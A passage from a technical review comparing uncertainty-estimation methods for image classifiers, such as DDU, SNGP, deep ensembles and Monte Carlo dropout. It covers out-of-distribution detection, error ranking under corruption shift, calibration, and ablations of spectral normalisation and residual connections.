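The credal wrapper in the last row of the table uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble but calculates uncertainty differently. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives, then finds the smallest and largest entropy that these ranges allow. The difference between the two entropies is its epistemic uncertainty. This raised the ensemble's near AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.918. That gain is much larger than the 0.002 gap between the ensemble and DDU, so whether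 DDU is as good as an ensemble depends on how the ensemble's uncertainty is calculated.

### Do single networks match ensembles?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the July 2026 survey, calls deep ensembles the gold standard but places DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection with little compute. The evidence here supports that rating for DDU on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet's near-OOD test.

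The rating is hard to defend for DUQ. It scored below softmax entropy on all three unfamiliar datasets in Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, and below the ordinary network on both of Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. It beat softmax entropy by less than a point on SVHN with two of the other architectures in Mukhoti and colleagues' 2023 version. It also beat the ordinary network in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where the ordinary network was unusually weak on SVHN. None of these comparisons includes DUE.

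Liu and colleagues claimed that SNGP is competitive with deep ensembles. Their experiments support this, but other groups' tests mostly do not. In Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, SNGP beat the ensemble on only one of five pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, SNGP did worse than the ensemble with both training sets, whether the unfamiliar data was similar to the training data or very different from it. Differences in scoring leave some room for doubt, but practitioners can't assume that SNGP will match an ensemble.

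Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for someone who needs one method for several tasks, with DDU as a reasonable alternative when computation is limited. That seems right for problems similar to CIFAR-10. For a dataset with many classes and few images of each, it would be sensible to compare DDU with plain softmax entropy first.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect result on these tests would not show that a score can identify wrong predictions. A detector that scores every SVHN image 1 and every CIFAR-10 image 0 separates the two datasets with an AUROC of 1, but it ranks the classifier's errors on CIFAR-10 no better than chance.

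Hofman and colleagues test error ranking separately, using familiar images. They discard the most uncertain predictions first and measure the accuracy of those that remain, averaged over all rejection rates. On ImageNet, the ensemble scored 0.935, DDU 0.928, the ordinary network 0.927 and SNGP 0.892. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose members shared everything except their output layers scored 0.994 on error ranking, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.993, but its AUROC on the near separation test was 0.502, no better than guessing.

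DDU's 0.928 is not evidence for its feature density, because Hofman and colleagues ranked its predictions by softmax entropy.

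## Tests on gradually worsening shift

Switching from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers is one large shift. Deployed models more often face gradual changes, such as a dirty lens or fading daylight, and still get some answers right as conditions worsen. Researchers simulate this by degrading labelled images in steps. The labels stay valid, so the same images can test whether an uncertainty score rises with the shift and whether wrong predictions get higher scores than right ones.

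### How researchers grade a shift

The 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and compression. (Some papers use an extended set of 19.) Cityscapes-C applies the same corruptions to street photographs for semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on.

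Severity levels are comparable only within one type of corruption. In the tests by Postels and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed above 80% at every level of brightness, but fell as low as about 20% when they reduced the contrast. An image can therefore look very different from the training data without being hard to classify.

Artificial corruptions are also a crude imitation of real driving conditions. Postels and colleagues built a more realistic test, CARLA-C, with the driving simulator CARLA. They trained segmentation networks on midday scenes from four simulated towns, then lowered the sun from 90° to 15° above the horizon in steps of 5°. From 15° above the horizon to 5° below it, they used steps of 1° because the scene changes fastest around sunset. They also increased the rain in four steps. Every test drive follows the same route past the same objects, so any change in the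 uncertainty comes from the light or the weather.

### Telling corrupted images from clean ones

Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well DDU separates corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones on four architectures (a Wide ResNet, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-110 and a DenseNet-121). They averaged the AUROC over the corruption types at each severity. The AUROC for DDU's feature density rose with severity on all four architectures. DDU did better than SNGP and softmax entropy, and often about as well as an ensemble of five models. In their plots, the averages for all methods range from roughly 0.6 at the mildest severity to between 0.8 and 0.9 at the strongest.

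An AUROC near 0.6 isn't a failure at the mildest severity, because a faint blur is barely a shift. Every severity is compared with the same clean images, so a rising AUROC is direct evidence that the density score tracks severity on average. It doesn't show that the score rises for every image, or that a blurred image and a noisy one get the same score when they are equally hard to classify.

The uncertainty of an ordinary network also tracks severity. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports the AUPR for separating CIFAR-10-C from clean images, averaged over 19 corruptions. For the softmax confidence of a plain network, the AUPR rose from 56.4% at severity 1 to 75.0% at severity 5. For the best method in the comparison, which did not include SNGP or DDU, it rose from 58.8% to 79.7%. Random scores would give 50% with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images.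 A rise with severity therefore doesn't show that a score is better than softmax, and tests should be judged by how much the score improves on softmax.

### The lift curve

Postels and colleagues ran the main comparison of how well these methods rank errors under shift. They used the AUROC with wrong predictions as the positives, along with a metric of their own based on the lift curve:

1. Sort all predictions from least to most uncertain.
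2. For each fraction q of the list, compute F(q), the accuracy of the predictions in that fraction.
3. Divide F(q) by the accuracy that a random order would give, which is the overall accuracy.
4. Average this ratio over all q and subtract 1. The result is the area under the lift curve, or AULC.
5. Divide by the AULC of a perfect order, in which every right prediction comes before every wrong one.

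The final number is the relative AULC (rAULC), which is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. Step 5 is meant to reduce the bias towards more accurate classifiers.

Suppose a classifier makes four predictions and the order from least to most uncertain is right, right, wrong, right. The values of F(q) are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing each by the overall accuracy, 3/4, gives four ratios that average 1.139, so the AULC is 0.139. A perfect order would give an AULC of 0.25, so the rAULC is 0.56. The AUROC is 0.67, because the wrong prediction is more uncertain than two of the three right ones.

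The rAULC penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the AUROC does, because an error at the front of the list lowers F(q) for every fraction after it. If the one wrong prediction in the example came first, the AUROC would be 0 and the rAULC would be −1.44.

### How well the methods rank errors

The comparison includes DUQ, SNGP and DDU, along with three methods that do not use spectral normalisation. MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, and DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart. Both then fit one Gaussian per class to the features, much as DDU does. PostNet learns a more flexible density for each class during training.

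Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for errors, followed by the rAULC. For the two segmentation datasets, Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C, every pixel counts as a prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 / 0.708 | 0.762 / 0.596 | 0.815 / 0.737 | 0.854 / 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.833 / 0.766 | 0.788 / 0.623 | 0.833 / 0.759 | 0.853 / 0.813 |
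| DDU | 0.673 / 0.441 | 0.635 / 0.339 | 0.731 / 0.542 | 0.467 / −0.038 |
| DUQ | 0.773 / 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| MIR | 0.790 / 0.697 | 0.726 / 0.514 | 0.729 / 0.564 | 0.744 / 0.619 |
| DCU | 0.794 / 0.706 | 0.750 / 0.558 | not tested | not tested |
| PostNet | 0.784 / 0.676 | 0.743 / 0.603 | not tested | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 / 0.833 | 0.824 / 0.713 | 0.835 / 0.751 | 0.863 / 0.812 |
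| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 / 0.829 | 0.818 / 0.726 | 0.846 / 0.785 | 0.843 / 0.730 |

On the corrupted photographs, Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble rank errors best, and SNGP is the best of the single-pass methods. On CIFAR-10-C, SNGP improves on softmax entropy by 0.051, the ensemble by 0.068 and dropout by 0.084. SNGP's improvement is good for its running time, which Postels and colleagues measured at 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.17 for dropout with ten samples. On CIFAR-100-C, however, SNGP achieves less than half the ensemble's improvement.

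DDU ranks errors much worse than softmax entropy on all four datasets. On CARLA-C its AUROC is 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, so wrongly labelled pixels tended to have more familiar-looking features than correctly labelled ones. In example images from Postels and colleagues, the networks labelled most of the sky as building when the sun was below the horizon, which may be part of the reason. If the features of a dark sky resemble those of a building at midday, the density there will be high. Traffic signs cover few pixels in the training data, so a correctly labelled sign could easily have a lower density.

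These figures pool all the severities with the clean images, which raises the AUROC of any score that tracks severity. If accuracy fell in equal steps from 90% on clean images to 40% at severity 5, a score equal to the severity would reach an AUROC of 0.71 without distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions at any single severity. Pooling therefore cannot explain DDU's poor results. The curves for individual severities show the same weakness in the density-based methods.

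### Does SNGP always beat softmax entropy?

Postels and colleagues report that SNGP scored slightly below softmax entropy on both metrics on CARLA-C (0.853 against 0.854, and 0.813 against 0.818). This contradicts their statement that SNGP is the only deterministic method that consistently outperforms softmax entropy. The differences are too small to show that SNGP is worse, but it had no measurable advantage on CARLA-C, the most realistic of the four shifts.

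The methods that need more compute did not consistently beat softmax entropy on CARLA-C either. Dropout scored lower on both metrics, and the ensemble scored higher on AUROC but lower on rAULC. This is surprising, because Postels and colleagues had expected softmax entropy to do poorly under shift, and their example images seem to support that. In the darkest scenes, the softmax network gave low uncertainty to sky it had mislabelled, while dropout and the deterministic methods shown gave higher uncertainty there. But a few images cannot show how a score ranks errors over a whole dataset, and a score that rises everywhere in a dark scene also rises for the pixels that the network labelled correctly.

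### Was the test fair to DDU?

Postels and colleagues' version of DDU performed much worse on CIFAR-10 than the original. It separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 0.663, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.948 with a ResNet-50. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar dataset, the AUROCs were 0.638 and 0.900. The classifier was also less accurate, at 88.4% instead of 94.9%. The cause is hard to identify, partly because Postels and colleagues' paper lists the network as a ResNet-50 in the main text and a ResNet-18 in the appendix. A density that separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 this poorly is unlikely to work well on other data, so the 0.673 on CIFAR-10-C is probably too low.

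The results with CIFAR-100 as the training set are better evidence. The same implementation of DDU separated SVHN from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.809, ahead of SNGP (0.795) and the ensemble (0.741), and it also beat both at separating CIFAR-10. Yet it had the lowest AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-100-C, at 0.635, far behind softmax entropy at 0.762. A faulty implementation can't easily explain why DDU's density detects unfamiliar datasets better than an ensemble but ranks errors much worse.

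DCU shows a milder version of the same pattern. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.992, but its AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.794, compared with 0.782 for softmax entropy. On CIFAR-100-C it did slightly worse than softmax entropy. A better implementation of DDU might therefore match softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C, but these results give little reason to expect feature density to do as well as SNGP or an ensemble.

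### Why feature density misses errors

Postels and colleagues' main explanation is that density does not depend on the prediction, so it can rank the uncertainty of two images in the wrong order. For example, it may assign more uncertainty to a brightened photograph of a horse that has unusual features but is easy to classify than to a slightly blurred photograph of a cat that has ordinary features but is easy to mistake for a dog.

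They support this by pointing out that SNGP, the most successful deterministic method, is the only one that derives its uncertainty from its predictive distribution. Using the prediction seems to help, but it isn't enough. DUQ's score also depends on its prediction, since it measures the distance to the centroid of the predicted class, yet DUQ ranked errors slightly worse than softmax entropy.

Their appendix also suggests a second explanation, that density leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, which dropout and ensembles include. This could explain why dropout and ensembles beat softmax entropy on the corrupted photographs, but not why softmax entropy beats DDU, because softmax entropy also comes from a single network with fixed weights.

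### The case for using density and entropy together

Defenders of DDU can reply that its density was meant only to flag unfamiliar inputs before softmax entropy ranks the rest, not to rank errors on its own. Mukhoti and colleagues' implementation flags an input if its density is lower than that of 99% of the training images.

Postels and colleagues did not test this two-step procedure. They scored DDU by its density alone, and the softmax entropy in their table comes from a separate, ordinary network. Their result is therefore fair evidence about density as an error score, but much weaker evidence about DDU used as its designers intended. Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark did rank DDU's errors by softmax entropy, but only on familiar images.

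The reply works best for mild shifts, where most inputs stay above the density threshold and entropy can rank them. Under a heavy shift, the procedure may flag nearly every input. Suppose a car drives into fog and 95% of its camera images fall below the threshold. Mukhoti and colleagues say that the softmax output should not be trusted for such images, so the procedure can't identify which of them the network has probably got right. That may be acceptable if the car can stop and hand over control. The procedure is less useful to a hospital that has bought a new scanner and still wants to process the easy cases automatically.

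A natural next step would be to learn how to combine density and entropy into an estimate of the chance of error. Postels and colleagues mention an earlier method, DEUP, that predicts a model's error from a density and an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but they don't include it in their comparison.

There is also evidence that density can rank errors well when there is no shift. Mukhoti and colleagues' 2023 paper compared DDU with five-sample dropout and a three-member ensemble on Pascal VOC, a segmentation dataset of everyday photographs. It measured how often predictions with low uncertainty were correct, how often wrong predictions had high uncertainty, and how often predictions were either correct with low uncertainty or wrong with high uncertainty. DDU's feature density did better than every other method on all three measures.

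These three results largely repeat one another. If every method flags the same share of pixels as uncertain and the networks are equally accurate, all three measures depend only on how many of the flagged pixels are errors. Mukhoti and colleagues set the thresholds by percentile, and the networks were about equally accurate, so the measures had to agree closely.

Even so, this is the opposite of the CARLA-C result. The most plausible explanation for the difference is that density detects errors caused by a lack of training data. On ordinary photographs, pixels from rare classes or in unusual surroundings have low density, and the network also mislabels them more often. At dusk, every pixel differs from the training data, and how much it differs may have little to do with whether the network mislabels it. Nobody has tested this by measuring the same DDU network on the same scenes before and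 after a shift, with density and entropy scored both separately and together.

### Calibration error on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues state that SNGP's designers had checked its calibration only on in-distribution data. In fact, Liu and colleagues reported expected calibration error on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C in 2020:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
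|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.239 |
| DUQ | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.119 | 0.281 |
| SNGP | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.117 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.202 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.138 |

On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, SNGP is about as well calibrated as the ensemble, and its calibration error is roughly half that of the ordinary network. But it is still far from well calibrated, since this error is five times its error on clean images.

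SNGP's average confidence also fell under the shift. Its accuracy dropped by 21 percentage points, from 95.9% on clean images to 74.6% on corrupted ones. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it must have been at least 94.1% on clean images and at most 83.6% on corrupted ones, a drop of at least 10 points.

On CIFAR-100-C, SNGP had lower calibration error than the ensemble, but the ensemble had the lower average negative log-probability of the correct label (2.28 against 2.63). The second measure also reflects accuracy and the ability to distinguish easy images from hard ones, so SNGP's lower calibration error doesn't mean its probabilities were better overall. Lowering every confidence by a similar amount can reduce calibration error under shift without better separating correct predictions from errors.

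### Tests from 2026

More recent tests on graded shift mostly use these methods as baselines for newer ones. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) compares SNGP on CIFAR-10-C with a method that builds random-feature Gaussian processes into a transformer's attention layers. The new method had lower calibration error and higher accuracy than SNGP at all five severities.

This is only weak evidence about SNGP as its designers used it. The most accurate network in the comparison classified 75.9% of clean images correctly, about 20 percentage points below the Wide ResNet in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the ranking could change with stronger networks. But the result suggests that random features can help calibration under shift in architectures quite unlike the one SNGP was designed for.

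The most relevant recent result for DDU comes from *ST-LoRA* (2026), which tested several methods on segmenting farm images under increasingly severe shifts. DDU used the least memory and computation at prediction time and was nearly the best calibrated on familiar images. But as the shift grew, its calibration worsened more than that of any other method, including dropout.

*ST-LoRA* attributes this to the weakness that Postels and colleagues found, but the two results are probably about different parts of DDU. Postels and colleagues tested how well DDU's density ranks errors, whereas a finding about calibration most likely concerns its softmax layer. If so, the calibration finding undermines the idea that softmax entropy can compensate where density performs poorly, at least when the shift is large.

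*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a Gaussian process with inducing points, the kind of output layer that DUE uses, on interpreting satellite images under increasing cloud cover. It did not test SNGP or DDU. At high cloud severity, the Gaussian process roughly halved the model's overconfidence at similar accuracy.

The common alternatives did worse. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen on clean data, left one model's calibration error at 0.40 under moderate cloud. An ensemble, the usual standard for judging single-network methods, reduced another model's calibration error by 0.009 at severity 1 and 0.026 at severity 3, but increased it by 0.027 at severity 5, the most severe shift.

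## Ablation studies: what normalisation and residual paths each contribute

SNGP and DDU each combine spectral normalisation, residual connections, and an output layer or density that turns features into an uncertainty score. Testing the whole method doesn't show how much each part contributes, so researchers run ablation studies, in which they remove or vary one part and keep the others fixed. The contribution of normalisation matters in practice because most pretrained image networks have residual connections but not spectral normalisation. If normalisation adds little, developers can fit a density to a network they already have instead of training a new one.

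### Normalisation with and without a Gaussian process

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without normalisation and with either a softmax or a Gaussian process output layer. All four have residual connections. The table gives the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C and the AUPR for detecting two unfamiliar datasets.

| Version | Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
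|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Normalisation alone | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process alone | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

On the corrupted images, spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process output layer each made calibration slightly worse alone, but together they cut the error by about 40%. If their effects were additive, SNGP's error would have risen to 0.200. The distance argument predicts this interaction. A Gaussian process can use distance from the data only if the features preserve it, whereas softmax doesn't use that distance, so preserving it better doesn't help.

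The same experiment gave slightly different results on CIFAR-100-C, where the Gaussian process alone lowered the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.166. Adding normalisation lowered it further to 0.117, but normalisation without the Gaussian process raised it from 0.239 to 0.272. So on both datasets, normalisation improved calibration under shift with a Gaussian process and worsened it with softmax.

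SNGP's bound of 6 is too high for the distance guarantee, so the match with theory is looser than it appears. Normalisation also restrains the weights in general, which might help whether or not it preserves distance. Separating these explanations requires a control that restrains the weights another way, such as the weight decay in a 2026 ablation.

On SVHN, adding either normalisation or the Gaussian process alone produces most of the apparent gain. But that gain is measured from the ordinary network's suspiciously low 0.781, which probably reflects the Dempster–Shafer score more than the network. Normalisation's contribution is safer to judge in networks that already have the Gaussian process, where it adds 0.014 on SVHN and 0.018 on CIFAR-100.

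### Changing only the bound

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, tested normalisation across several methods. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation and with bounds of 3 and 7, and applied each method to all three. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs.

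| Method | Unfamiliar dataset | No normalisation | Bound of 3 | Bound of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | SVHN | 94.51 | 94.10 | 94.12 |
| DDU | SVHN | 93.61 | 94.59 | 94.81 |
| DDU | CIFAR-100 | 88.96 | 89.03 | 88.96 |
| DDU | Textures | 95.62 | 95.56 | 95.68 |
| SNGP | SVHN | 87.03 | 94.23 | 86.31 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | 86.47 | 88.42 | 86.49 |
| SNGP | Textures | 98.18 | 96.05 | 98.17 |

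Normalisation improved DDU's result on SVHN by about one point and made almost no difference on the other five datasets. Steger and colleagues note that Mukhoti and colleagues also found little difference in their own ablations. Steger and colleagues propose a method that puts ten linear output layers on one shared network and trains them to disagree on images from other sources. Normalisation made little difference to this method too. With CIFAR-100 as the source of those images, its AUROC on SVHN was 96.29% without normalisation and 96.30% with a bound of 3. Steger and colleagues conclude that normalisation has minimal impact when the network has residual connections.

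SNGP is an exception to that conclusion. A bound of 3 raised its AUROC by seven points on SVHN and four on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered it by two on textures. With a bound of 7, its AUROC was roughly the same as without normalisation, presumably because few of the network's weight matrices reach a spectral norm of 7.

One plausible reason that normalisation matters for SNGP but not for DDU is that DDU estimates each class's covariance from the features, so it adapts to their scale. If one network stretches a feature ten times as much as another, DDU's estimate of the spread in that direction is also ten times as large, and the ranking of inputs by density stays the same. SNGP's kernel has a fixed length scale, so the stretch changes its similarities. Two inputs that differ by 0.5 in that feature have a similarity of 0.88, but after the stretch they differ by 5 and their similarity is about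 0.000004. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Steger and colleagues tested this explanation.

The two groups also used SNGP differently. Liu and colleagues trained the features and the Gaussian process together, while Steger and colleagues attached the Gaussian process to features from a network they had already trained with softmax, so the features could not adapt to the kernel. SNGP may be less sensitive to the bound with joint training.

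### Comparing different architectures

Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison of VGG-16 with a normalised ResNet-18 could not isolate the effect of normalisation or residual connections, because the two architectures also differ in other ways. Steger and colleagues repeated the test with more networks, measuring how well DDU's density separated clear digits from unfamiliar characters and clothing. The AUROC was 84.1% with LeNet, 97.4% with VGG-11, 97.8% with VGG-16 and 99.8% with a normalised ResNet-18. LeNet and VGG-16 are almost 14 points apart although both lack residual connections, so the two points between VGG-16 and ResNet-18 could easily come from something other than residual connections.

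Depth alone doesn't explain the differences either. VGG-11 separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits better than the deeper VGG-16 did, at 98.2% against 96.4%. LeNet may have done poorly partly because its density uses only 84 features, compared with 512 in the other three networks.

### Removing residual connections from one architecture

A better test starts with one architecture and removes its residual connections. Charpentier and colleagues did this for two methods, DUE and NatPN (natural posterior network). NatPN fits a flexible density to the features during training and, where that density is low, moves its predicted probabilities towards a default. For each method, they compared networks without residual connections, with residual connections, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation.

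They used a ResNet-18 for MNIST and the CIFAR datasets and a Wide ResNet for Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In the normalised version, they applied the bound to the linear, convolutional and batch normalisation layers throughout training. They used validation data to choose the bounds, which were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN.

Charpentier and colleagues plot the results of this comparison but do not tabulate them. The full combination improved OOD detection on the easier tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not significantly improve it on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. The gains also varied between OOD datasets. Accuracy on shifted data sometimes fell, as it did for the coloured digits.

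Charpentier and colleagues credit residual connections with most of the protection against collapse, and a toy problem helps to explain why. Two round clusters of points sit side by side at the same height, so a classifier can ignore vertical position. Without residual connections, the network did ignore it, and NatPN's density stayed high for points far above or below the clusters. Residual connections prevented this. When the researchers added normalisation with a loose bound, the network behaved much like one with residual connections alone.

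Bounds of 4 and 5 are loose, so the normalised networks in the main comparison may have differed little from those with only residual connections. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the usual amount of normalisation adds little on harder datasets, but weak evidence about tight normalisation. Removing residual connections can also make a network harder to train, which might worsen its features for reasons unrelated to distance.

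Charpentier and colleagues also trained the network to reconstruct each input from its features, as another way to stop it from discarding information. This did not prevent collapse on the toy problem. It improved results slightly on MNIST but not on harder datasets. The reconstructed CIFAR images had lost detail, so the reconstruction penalty had evidently not forced the features to keep it.

### Normalisation without residual connections

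Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) test normalisation without residual connections in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*. A graph neural network labels the nodes of a graph using each node's own attributes and those of its neighbours. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the labels are subjects. Fuchsgruber and colleagues used a standard graph convolutional network with one hidden layer and normalised its weights to a scale of 0.5, 1 or 2.

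One of the scores they tested is the energy score, −log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the score of class k. It is high when all class scores are low. Their own method, GEBM, adds a Gaussian density on the features and combines the energies of a node, its neighbourhood and its wider cluster. The table gives the AUROC in percent for detecting papers on subjects left out of training and papers whose attributes they replaced with random noise.

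| Normalisation | Energy, new subjects | Energy, noise | GEBM, new subjects | GEBM, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 26.4 | 91.6 | 86.6 |
| Scale of 0.5 | 60.3 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 99.6 |
| Scale of 1 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 29.9 | 99.6 |
| Scale of 2 | 84.1 | 2.6 | 89.4 | 99.6 |

Normalisation helped GEBM detect noise but made both scores worse at detecting new subjects. At the two tighter settings, GEBM usually assigned lower uncertainty to papers on new subjects than to papers on familiar ones. This is consistent with the theory, in which normalising a network without residual paths can encourage collapse. The tighter settings may also have made the classifier less accurate, which would affect both scores regardless of any change in distances.

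*Residual connection* can also mean different things. *Understanding Human Activity with Uncertainty Measure for Novelty in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) argues that ordinary residual connections blur distances in graph networks, and proposes normalising the connections themselves. The connections it studies apply a learned weight matrix W to the input instead of passing it on unchanged. They can therefore discard information even if the largest singular value of W is limited. Image networks often use such a learned connection where a block changes the resolution, so even a ResNet does not carry its input unchanged throughout.

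### Does a stronger constraint improve error ranking?

Most of these ablations measure separation, but Postels and colleagues studied error ranking, using a small three-layer network. The correlation between the strength of the constraint and error-ranking quality was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP.

A positive correlation here means that a stronger constraint was associated with better error ranking. A stronger constraint means a larger penalty weight λ in DUQ but a smaller bound c in SNGP and DDU, so correlating error-ranking quality with c itself would reverse the signs for those two methods.

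On this reading, only SNGP benefited, which fits the finding that normalisation helps a Gaussian process more than a density. DUQ's strong negative correlation is not evidence about spectral normalisation, because DUQ uses a gradient penalty instead. A correlation also does not measure the size of the effect, so a value of −0.83 could describe a steep decline in error ranking or a tiny but steady one.

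The correlations are weak evidence about distance preservation because the distance guarantee does not cover a plain stack of three layers, or any layer that turns an image into a shorter vector.

### Probabilistic skip connections

If normalisation is meant to stop the final features from collapsing, an alternative is to use features from an earlier layer, before the collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) adds a path from such a layer of a trained network to a new output model. The original weights do not change, so the network does not need to be retrained with normalisation.

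They choose the layer using two measures of neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull all examples of a class towards a single point in feature space. The first is tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_T), where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_T is their covariance around the overall mean, and the trace adds up the variances of the individual features. For one feature and two equally common classes, with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1 each, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so the ratio is 0.2. If training shrinks the variance within each class to 0.25, the ratio falls to 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06.

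The other measure is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation image to the class with the nearest mean. Early layers have high ratios because they have discarded little, but they classify poorly. The procedure looks for a layer that does well on both:

1. Compute the collapse ratio and the nearest-mean accuracy at every layer.
2. Among the layers with a ratio above 0.2, choose the most accurate one. If its ratio is very close to 0.2, use the next layer as well.
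3. Compress the chosen layer's output into a short vector.
4. Fit one Gaussian per class to these vectors to detect unfamiliar inputs, as in DDU, and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to make predictions.

The compression step is necessary because intermediate layers are large. A full covariance matrix for the chosen ResNet-50 layer would have about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss instead compute a separate covariance for each channel and then use a Tucker decomposition, which resembles principal component analysis but works on arrays with more than two dimensions.

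Their measurements also show what normalisation does inside a network. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, the collapse ratio fell below 0.2 well before the final layer. With normalisation, this didn't happen until the final layer. Normalisation also lowered nearest-mean accuracy in all but the last two layers, so the classes separated later in the network. A bound used in practice can therefore change the features noticeably, even though the theory provides no guarantee at that setting.

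However, the collapse ratio can miss feature collapse, because it measures how much familiar examples of one class differ, not whether unfamiliar inputs stay apart from them. In the earlier two-attribute problem, where the label is the sign of x₁, a layer could have x₁ as its only feature. The variance within each class would be 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 and the total variance 1, so the ratio would be 0.36, well above the cutoff. Nearest-mean accuracy would also be almost perfect. The procedure could therefore choose this layer, even though it maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same point.

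Jimenez and Katzfuss ran a version of this problem on a small network with residual connections. With a tight bound, the final features differed between two inputs that differed only in x₂. With a looser bound, they merged the two inputs, although an earlier layer kept them separate. This conflicts with the result from Charpentier and colleagues' toy problem, where residual connections prevented collapse even with a loose bound. Network width may explain the difference, since Charpentier and colleagues used layers of 128 units and Jimenez and Katzfuss mostly used layers of two.

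### Can an earlier layer replace normalisation?

Jimenez and Katzfuss trained networks on the clear and ambiguous digits of Dirty-MNIST. They used density to separate digits from clothing, and entropy to separate ambiguous digits from clear ones. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

| Network | Clothing against digits | Ambiguous against clear digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
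| ResNet-18 with normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 with an earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with an earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The ordinary ResNet-18 already separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, which left normalisation little to improve. The results therefore don't show that an earlier layer can replace normalisation. Normalisation also made entropy less effective for identifying ambiguous digits.

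Using an earlier layer of the same trained VGG-16, which has no residual connections, raised the AUROC for clothing from 0.93 to 1.00. The information needed to recognise clothing was therefore present in the network, but its last layers had discarded much of it. This weakens the argument that feature density only works in networks with residual connections.

Jimenez and Katzfuss also measured calibration on familiar CIFAR-10 images with a Wide ResNet. The calibration error was 0.023 for the ordinary network, 0.022 with normalisation and 0.005 with an earlier layer. The earlier-layer version lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and it also used a different output model, the linear classifier with a Laplace approximation. Steger and colleagues found that applying a Laplace approximation to the final layer of a Wide ResNet, without moving to an earlier one, reduced the calibration error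 from 0.023 to 0.011. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the output model.

The experiments include no corrupted images and no separation test as difficult as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They suggest that earlier layers are a promising option for networks that developers cannot retrain, but they do not show whether the resulting scores track a gradual shift or identify the network's errors during such a shift.

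### When to use normalisation

The evidence for normalisation is strongest when the output layer is a Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues' calibration results, Steger and colleagues' results with a bound of 3, and Postels and colleagues' correlation for SNGP all support it, although each comparison has its own flaw. The right bound probably depends on the network, since a bound of 6 worked for Liu and colleagues' Wide ResNet while 7 had almost no effect on a ResNet-18.

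For a density fitted to a network with residual connections, it seems reasonable to start without normalisation, because retraining the network with it improves AUROC on SVHN by only one point. If the network has no residual connections, normalisation alone has little support from theory or experiment, and it is better to try fitting the density to an earlier layer first.

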